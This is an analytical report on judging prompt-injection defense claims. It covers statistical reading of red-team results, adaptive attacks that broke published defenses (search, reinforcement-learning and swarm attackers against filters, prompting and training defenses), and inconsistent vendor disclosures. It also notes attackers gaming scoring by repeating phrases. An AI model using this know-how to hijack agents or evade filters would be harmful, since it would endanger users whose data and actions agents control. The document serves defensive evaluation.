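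What a buyer should conclude from a passed test depends heavily on what they believed before it. A buyer who thinks only 5% of defenses are robust should raise that estimate to 32% for a product that passes an adaptive test. That is a large increase, but the product is still more likely to be fragile than robust.

Kaur applies the same argument to red teams. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on the gap between how often the team breaks unsafe systems and how often it breaks acceptable ones. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test looking for a one-in-a-thousand failure. If another team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five of its failed campaigns give less evidence than one from the first team. A team's high attack success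 rate on other products is therefore a poor credential on its own.

Kaur also recommends a positive control, which means running the same attacks on a system known to be vulnerable. For an agent, this could be the product with its safeguards switched off. If the testers can't break that version either, their failure to break the full product is very weak evidence that it is secure.

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second team starting from scratch would add a second trial. If the two trials were independent, passing both would raise the chance in the example from 69% to 95%.

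That calculation assumes the buyer hears about every campaign. Suppose instead that a vendor commissions five campaigns and publishes only a pass. A fragile product has a 41% chance of passing at least one of the five, and a robust product is almost certain to. The published pass then raises the buyer's estimate that the product is robust to only 38%, even though the test was good.

### How a test can flatter a product

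A vendor can tune its defense on the attacks it later uses for testing. Nasr and colleagues found that a carefully tuned prompt could block a fixed set of attacks, but much the same kinds of new attack succeeded with or without it. Tuning can even move a weakness elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis relay an example from Anthropic in which training a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user pasted in. A test that covered only tool results would have missed the new problem.

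Near-duplicate attacks make a test look larger than it is. In November 2026, Zorz covered an experiment by a team from three universities, including Waterloo. The team ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check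 by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks on them already worked against the unprotected model. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups, so luck is a less likely explanation.

The experiment was about training, but duplicates distort test results in the same way. If a vendor reports that its agent blocked 10,000 different attacks, the formula for zero successes gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the attack success rate. If those attacks are rewordings of 30 techniques, and the rewordings add no new information, the bound is closer to 10%.

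People also produce duplicate attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies from the contest data, and later found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Testers can find such groups with software and have a person check them. In *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of attacks made in a game, a coder who did not know the study's questions examined 130 pairs of texts, each pair taken from a single group. The coder judged every pair to be edited copies, and judged that both texts used the same technique in 98% of pairs.

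Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting coverage, the share of known attack techniques that worked at least once, alongside the success rate. To show why, they cite a comparison of two search strategies. The one that kept exploiting whatever had worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the one that kept exploring succeeded 40% of the time but found 81.

The vendor may also have tested a configuration that customers don't get. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions, than through its API without them. A business that builds its own agent through the API can't assume the better result. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, safeguards cut the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

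Test conditions can also make a product look worse. To compare the models fairly, Dziemian and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in most of the contest models. When they later reran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

A narrow definition of a successful attack also helps the vendor. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. But sending a user's files to a stranger does harm even if the user finds out. When Opus 4.5 took a harmful action, it met the other criteria only 24% of the time. This implies that it took harmful actions on roughly 2% of attempts, about four times the headline rate of 0.5%.

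Automatic judges add their own errors to test results. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers beat half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. The second system's vendor could then claim that its product is more secure than the first when it isn't.

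Finally, products change after the test. When Anthropic published its Claude Code results on August 7, 2026, it compared them with versions from July 17 and noted that OpenAI had since updated the competing safeguard.

### The opposite error

A high attack success rate in a hard test does not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. In the contest, attackers could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of that kind, not as the frequency of real attacks. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker similar advantages, and point out that a real attacker rarely knows the system so well and risks detection with every failed attempt. Anthropic likewise warns that the 7% miss rate it measured on attacks built to defeat its classifier does not directly indicate the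 miss rate on real traffic.

To estimate expected harm from a test result, a buyer also has to estimate how often attacks arrive. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day, one in 100,000 contains a competent attack, and 5% of those attacks succeed. That would mean about 0.18 successful attacks a year, or one every five or six years. A single customer might reasonably accept that. A vendor with 10,000 such customers should expect about 1,800 successful attacks a year, and attacks will soon become more frequent if criminals notice that they work.

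## Published defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers who invent a defense against prompt injection usually test it themselves before publishing, much as vendors test their own products. Many of these defenses are public, so other researchers can attack them and compare the results with the original claims. Most of the defenses retested so far did far worse once attackers adapted to them.

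### The precedent from image classifiers

In the 2010s, researchers found that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and others proposed many defenses. A number of these resisted fixed attacks but failed in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks to them, as Ma, Li and colleagues recount in *AutoDojo* (2026). Researchers proposing new defenses then began running their own adaptive tests. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques to break thirteen defenses whose developers had already run such tests. The developers hadn't adapted their attacks well enough, and a vendor's own adaptive test can fail in the same way.

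Work on defending image classifiers had one partial success. Nasr and colleagues note that classifiers became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Training on a fixed collection of attacks did not have this effect.

### Twelve defenses from four families

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the image studies, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies all sell agents, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate how easily defenses fail. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

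The team chose 12 defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks.

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. RPO uses an automated search to find a prompt that discourages harmful answers.
- **Training.** The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
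- **Filters.** The team tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text has taken over. MELON, described earlier, relies on a concealed second run.

### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, and scores how close each came to the goal. It then revises the most promising ones and tries again. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that fails against any version of this loop is not robust.

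The team used four kinds of attacker. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to a text would push the model toward the attacker's goal, which requires access to the model's internals. The team found this method unreliable for language models and used it only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacker was a language model. The team gave it the part of the paper that explained the defense, let it make five attempts per session, and trained it further on whatever had scored well.

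In the search attacks, one language model rewrote the best earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The grades helped the search improve before its first success, when a simple pass or fail would have rated every attempt the same. Each search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, though most stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The last kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and they earned more points for shorter attacks.

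For each defense, the team chose the attack they expected to work best. They also checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes exploit the scoring. In the StruQ tests, for example, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't show whether the defense worked.

### Original and new success rates

The team tested eight of the defenses in 80 attack scenarios on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks while reading text that may contain an attack. The table gives results for the seven that can be added to an existing model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark.

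| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

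The eighth defense, MetaSecAlign, is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which the search attack raised to 96%.

The other four defenses did no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defense missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense. Most of the 12 original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

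Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already held the static attack to 5% by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so even the static test would have shown a developer that it did very little.

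The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A company could therefore have added any of the seven defenses to the model and truthfully reported a 0% attack success rate, even though the defense had contributed nothing to it. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense and in 47% to 81% with one.

The static and adaptive columns also differ in the number of attempts, since the template is a single fixed text and the search could try hundreds. Some of the increase must therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from adapting to the defense, and this study doesn't separate the two.

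PIGuard did best of the seven, but an agent using it completed only 39% of its users' tasks, compared with 74% without it. A filter can stop many attacks by being so strict that it also blocks a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks did not look harmful out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would flag even more ordinary messages.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both the human attackers and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search got one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

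However, most individual submissions failed. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. In another, against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Each comparison covers a single scenario, and contestants differed widely in skill and effort, so these rates are weak evidence of how much either defense helped.

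### Adaptation or repetition?

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, comes closer to separating the effects of learning and persistence. Three models attacked one another in 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered everything it had tried, while the defender started each round fresh. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were still rising when the contests stopped.

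In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues also ran attackers that could not see their earlier attempts. These attackers had the same 15 tries but won none of 36 contests, while attackers with memory won 13 of 36. Nearly all the benefit of the extra rounds in those scenarios therefore came from learning.

The same study helps explain why old attacks are weak tests. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks, which worked again 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten but only 12% of the time against the other models. A vendor that tests its product with attacks developed against someone else's model can therefore expect few of them to succeed, even if its own defense is poor.

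The defenders in this benchmark produced only text and had no real tools, so the percentages are not rates for agent products. The comparison between attackers with and without memory doesn't depend on whether the defenders had tools.

### Later tests of the same defenses

Other teams have since broken some of the same defenses by different methods. *PISmith* (2026), the paper on the attack tool mentioned earlier, reports that static attacks rarely beat the smaller version of MetaSecAlign. The tool beat it 87% of the time with one attempt and every time with ten.

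*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the 12 defenses against six adaptive attacks. It took the success rate of the best attack on each defense and averaged these rates. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

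These increases are smaller than those Nasr et al. found, and may still be overstated. He et al. measured the success rate of static attacks on 420 cases, but that of adaptive attacks on 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset". Static attacks would probably also have succeeded more often on those 40, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

Adaptive tests can also reverse how defenses rank in static tests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods on several models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the method that did better against static attacks did worse against an attacker trained to beat it. That attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the other method.

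Some developers now make narrower claims about their defenses. *RAISED*, published in October 2026, describes a training method and reports a failed attempt to attack it with PISmith. Because PISmith never found a working attack to learn from, the paper concludes that the failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks. He et al. went further and tested their own defense, RETA, against six adaptive attacks, each of which succeeded less than 10% of the time. That is much better evidence than a static result, but Tramèr and colleagues' experience with image defenses is a reason to wait for outsiders to test RETA.

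### Stronger attackers

By late 2026, the best models had become much harder to hijack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks collected in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

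Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they could query the target up to 320 times in each of 100 simulated scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested. It resisted in 87% of scenarios for the first 150 queries and in 66% for all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for all 320 queries in 10% of scenarios, and three leading open-weight models did so in 1% each.

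The result depended heavily on the attacking model. In the tests above, the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. When three weaker Gemini models attacked instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. If Google had used only those attackers, it could have reported a perfect score from an adaptive test. A vendor that doesn't name the attacking model therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge an adaptive test.

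These figures also exclude much of what protects a real product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses that Google adds around its Gemini models. The attacker's goal was usually a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure. The team wanted to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, and a model may refuse an obviously harmful action only because it recognizes the harm. Gemini 4 Argon might therefore resist real theft more than 66% of the time.

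In a separate test, the team used harmful goals from AgentDojo to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's added defenses switched on. The attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, so Gemini's resistance was 92.5%, compared with 1% in the main test. But the attacking model, the goals and the number of queries also differed between the two tests, so the comparison can't show how much the added defenses helped.

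### Checks in application code

If attackers can persuade the model, one answer is to put the protection in ordinary software, which can't be persuaded. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in April 2026 in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave a chatbot three secrets, such as an access code, and had an automated attacker try to extract them by talking to it. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds.

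Every defense that relied on the model's own judgment eventually failed. Telling the model never to reveal credentials held for 49 rounds, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt held for 277. The second defense leaked only a fragment of its instructions in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made it look strong. Screening the user's messages before the model saw them failed after 39 rounds. A filter in application code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden prompt leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks by Deep and colleagues' count, though their paper also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.

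Deep and colleagues' test was almost certain to report zero leaks whether or not any secrets got out, because the filter blocked exact matches and the scoring system also looked for exact matches. If the model had revealed a secret in code or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the scoring system would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells testing of this kind, and the paper recommends the company's product.

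Another of their results supports combining defenses. When they removed the output filter from a stack of all the defenses, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counted for 0.30. So the remaining defenses had each failed alone, but together they kept all three secrets from leaking verbatim in that run.

The argument for output filtering still holds within limits. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but a developer can list a few secrets in advance and check the output for them. Code checks work best when the developer can specify exactly what to forbid. An email assistant's developer can't list every private sentence in a user's inbox, but can list approved recipients.

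AutoDojo provides better evidence for such checks in agents. Ma and colleagues retested ten defenses, including four that restrict what the agent can do. Two of those four, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from, so rewording an attack does not defeat them if their rules are correct. Progent limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request. With Progent, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% with no defense. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE each lowered the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. Ma led ROPE's development, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

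### Do these results apply to products?

There are several objections to concluding from these studies that every vendor's defense is worthless, and some of them are valid.

Nasr and colleagues did not choose their 12 defenses at random, so nobody can infer from their results what share of all defenses would fail. They say they wanted to show that current evaluations are misleading, not to rank defenses or test them against every attack. That is a fair reply, and 12 failures across four families are enough to establish their point about evaluations.

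The selection still limits what the study shows about products. The team left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The text arrives too late to change the plan. The team adds, correctly, that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But leaving them out means the study provides little evidence about the designs most likely to withstand attack. Vendors that enforce such limits in code can therefore object that the results don't cover their products, but vendors that rely on a prompt or a filter can't. Several of the filters tested were already more than research prototypes. Model Armor is a Google product, and Meta released PromptGuard for developers to use.

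A vendor might also object that the attackers had too much help. In the search attacks on filters, they could see the filter's confidence score, which a real product would probably hide. Nasr and colleagues respond that security research has long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. They were testing whether the defenses work, not how much computing power it takes to break them, and they don't consider a defense secure if an attacker can break it in a day with a group of processors.

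AutoDojo allows a rough check of how much this access mattered. Its attacker wasn't told which defense it faced, received only the success rate of each attempt, and had six rounds of revision. PIGuard had blocked every static attack on the GPT-4o-mini agent, but this much weaker attacker succeeded 28% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Both rates are well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues recorded against PIGuard, although the models and scenarios differ. Generous access therefore probably explains some of the very high success rates, but a defense with a perfect static score can fail against an attacker without it.

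Some tests were also easier for the defender than ordinary use because the user's instructions specified everything. People use agents partly to avoid having to do that. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked best when users gave vague instructions, such as asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list stored online. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time on tasks of this kind and 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything.

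A more serious objection is that products combine several defenses, while Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defenses one at a time. They reply that adding more filters doesn't fix the underlying problem and that their attacks beat combinations too. Their data partly support this. Attacks still succeeded in 94% of scenarios when MetaSecAlign was combined with Protect AI's filter, and in 84% when it was combined with MELON. But a second defense can help, since adding PIGuard reduced the success rate from 96% to 64%.

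*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft-led contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant protected by layered defenses. To succeed, an attacker's email had to reach the assistant, get past the defenses, and make the assistant send a particular message. The organizers told participants which defenses they faced and how far each attempt had got, but did not show them the assistant's replies.

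In the first phase, under 1% of about 371,000 submissions succeeded. The detectors caught roughly 88% of the emails that would otherwise have worked, stopping some 21,400 and missing about 3,000. Evading detection seems to have made attacks weaker. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19% of the submissions that the detectors flagged, but only 4% of those they missed.

The share of teams that eventually won is more useful than the share of submissions that worked. In the level where teams had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defenses together. The organizers then strengthened the defenses and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. That phase had fewer participants and lasted only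 five weeks, so it doesn't show that the combination was unbreakable. The organizers also changed several defenses at once, so they can't tell which change mattered.

A vendor can therefore reasonably argue that the failure of a single defense in a laboratory doesn't prove that its whole product is weak. The product may also require confirmation for risky actions or suspend suspicious accounts, which these studies did not test. But this layering argument gives a buyer no evidence that the product is strong. That evidence has to come from a test that attacks the product with all its layers switched on and reports how often it failed.

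A defense can be useful without being unbreakable, since making attacks harder will deter some attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, but the benefit depends on how much harder a given defense makes attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 14, a difference no attacker would notice. PIGuard raised it to 46. In the Microsoft contest, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions to beat the text classifier and 506 to beat the judge. Needing 506 attempts is a serious deterrent to a person typing emails, but a program can make that many unattended.

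The attacker may also need to find a working attack only once. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, about two thirds worked again. Someone who needs 500 attempts to hijack a popular assistant can practice on their own account and then send the working attack to thousands of other users. A defense that makes attacks harder to find therefore protects a custom agent at one company much better than a product with millions of identical copies.

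## How leading AI developers report prompt injection results

Few buyers can run attacks like these themselves, so most depend on the figures that developers publish. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two disclosures matched. The companies had run such different tests that their results can't be used to tell which model was easier to hijack. Anthropic's results looked the worst, with attacks on its newest model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeding 31.5% of the time in a browser without safeguards. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 implied a success rate of 3.7%.

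### Claude Opus 4.8 on four surfaces

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reported prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. The tool use test was a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios and a fixed set of attacks that had worked on several earlier models. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of success.

The results below are from the other three tests, all run with the model's extended reasoning on. The safeguards include probes, small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection.

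| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successful attempts, without / with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without / with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 57.5% / 37.5% |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 7.14% / 5.11% | 50.0% / 57.1% |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 31.5% / 0.5% | 62.8% / 3.9% |

Safeguards made a large difference in the browser but very little in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface directly. The share of computer-use scenarios with at least one successful attack appeared to rise from 50.0% to 57.1%, but only because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. With only 14 scenarios, each one moves the rate by about seven percentage points.

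Extended reasoning lowered the success rate of coding attacks on the unprotected model from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised the success rate of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%.

Anthropic says professional red-teamers developed the browser attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and that it then reused them on Opus 4.8. VentureBeat, by contrast, described the attacker as adapting in real time. Anthropic acknowledges that the reused attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model, so both 31.5% and 0.5% could be too low for an attacker who works on Opus 4.8 directly. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the red-teamers had to get past the safeguards while developing the attacks, which matters a great deal for the 0.5% figure.

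People attacked Claude Opus 4.8 directly in a one-week contest that Anthropic held with Gray Swan. The contest had 12 scenarios, and contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 but better than comparable models from other companies, even though Claude ran without its extra protections and the other companies' models ran in their publicly available form.

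### OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had one prompt injection result, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, describes the same test, in which attacks place instructions in a tool's output to override those of the user or developer. Higher scores are better.

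The previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 0.998. The drop to 0.963 means that the share of successful attacks rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Such changes are easy to overlook when scores are close to 1.

Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" for Gemini 3. As VentureBeat noted in March, the company described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates by surface. The claim would be true whether the rate had fallen from 90% to 80% or from 2% to 1%. Google also published a report on red teaming under its safety framework, but the report did not cover prompt injection.

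Meta's figures are for LlamaFirewall, a set of protections that developers can add to an agent, rather than for a model. According to VentureBeat, two of its parts, a classifier called PromptGuard 2 and an auditing tool called AlignmentCheck, together cut the attack success rate on the public AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. That reduction is useful, but Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive search to defeat a PromptGuard classifier in nearly every AgentDojo scenario, though they tested it without AlignmentCheck.

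### Why the figures cannot be ranked

A buyer cannot reliably rank the four companies by these results, even after converting OpenAI's score to an attack success rate. The rates would be 1.75% for Meta, 3.7% for OpenAI and 31.5% for Anthropic, with no figure for Google, but they differ in almost every respect other than the unit.

OpenAI tested connectors, while Anthropic's figure comes from tests on web pages. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more than four times as often in the browser as in coding, but the two tests also used different attacks. If Anthropic had published only the coding result, its model would have looked far more secure.

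The attackers also varied widely in quality, which can greatly affect the results, as Anthropic's coding tests show. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, later found nothing that worked on Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version against older models. That version broke 23 of the 40 coding scenarios on Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns readers not to compare these results with those in earlier cards. Much of the difference comes from the stronger attacker, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that Claude had become much less secure. OpenAI's connector test used only known attacks, so it was a far easier test for GPT-5.5.

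OpenAI and Meta also gave no figures for repeated attempts. When each browser scenario was attempted ten times on Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded at least once in 62.8% of scenarios, about twice the per-attempt rate.

The ranking also mixes protected and unprotected systems. Meta's 1.75% was measured with its guardrails, while Anthropic's 31.5% was measured without its safeguards. If the buyer uses Anthropic's figure with safeguards, 0.5%, Anthropic moves from last place to first.

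Two tests can rank one company's models in opposite orders. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarizes results that OpenAI published in August 2026 from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, where the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

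Luna was therefore the most secure of the three on one test and the least secure on the other. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so its own test may largely measure how well the models learned to resist that attacker. The models also differed by less than one percentage point on that test, compared with 24 points on Gray Swan's. The Gray Swan result is more useful to a buyer worried about attacks from other sources.

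### Finished products and bare models

The 0.5% figure applies to customers using most of Anthropic's own agent products, where its probes run by default. VentureBeat reports that the model comes without those safeguards through the API, or programming interface, so the 31.5% figure applies to companies that use the API to build their own agents.

If a travel agency builds a browsing assistant on Opus 4.8 through the API and repeats the 0.5% figure to its customers, it is citing a result measured on Anthropic's own products, such as its Chrome extension. On the same test, about 60 times as many attacks succeeded against the model alone, which is what the agency is paying for.

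The agency's assistant might still be safer than 31.5% suggests if, for example, the agency added its own filter, limited the assistant to a few airline sites, or blocked it from making payments. But then neither of Anthropic's figures would apply to the assistant, and the agency would have to test it.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, leave a similar gap for users of its own products. When Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. But Cowork always runs the probes, so people who leave auto mode off have the probes without the classifier, and Anthropic tested neither of its two configurations that way. Their rate is presumably between zero and 3.70%, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

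A model's name can also cover more than one version. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding agent Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July version. OpenAI reported a score of 1.000 on the connector test for the August version, so that score doesn't apply to people using Sol in Codex. OpenAI also ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for most use, so the results may not hold for customers who choose a higher setting.

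Businesses that connect a model to their own software should also check which test a score comes from. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors in OpenAI's June card but 0.910 on function calling, where the model calls functions defined by a developer. The function-calling score is probably more relevant to a business building its own agent.

### A benchmark that two developers share

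OpenAI has disclosed much more since VentureBeat's comparison. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its connector and function-calling tests because recent models' scores were too close to perfect to tell the models apart. Anthropic had retired its older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason.

OpenAI now reports prompt injection results from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and from outside the company. GPT-Red is a much harder test than a list of known attacks. In an internal copy of the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, OpenAI found that GPT-Red successfully attacked the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. However, GPT-Red's results are weaker evidence because OpenAI also uses it in training.

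The outside result comes from the same Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic adopted for Opus 5. The benchmark grew out of that contest and covers coding, computer use and other tools. Dziemian and colleagues include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American government institutes that test AI. Both companies report the chance that an attack succeeds at least once within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

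Anthropic and OpenAI report results from similar but not identical prompt injection tests, the closest the developers have come to a common measure. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round, and reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The companies' results differ even for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

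Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Astra is four times easier to hijack, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models differently. OpenAI's set of attacks seems to be harder, which would raise Astra's figure. But OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them, which would lower Astra's figure relative to Opus 5's. The published results don't show how far these two differences cancel out.

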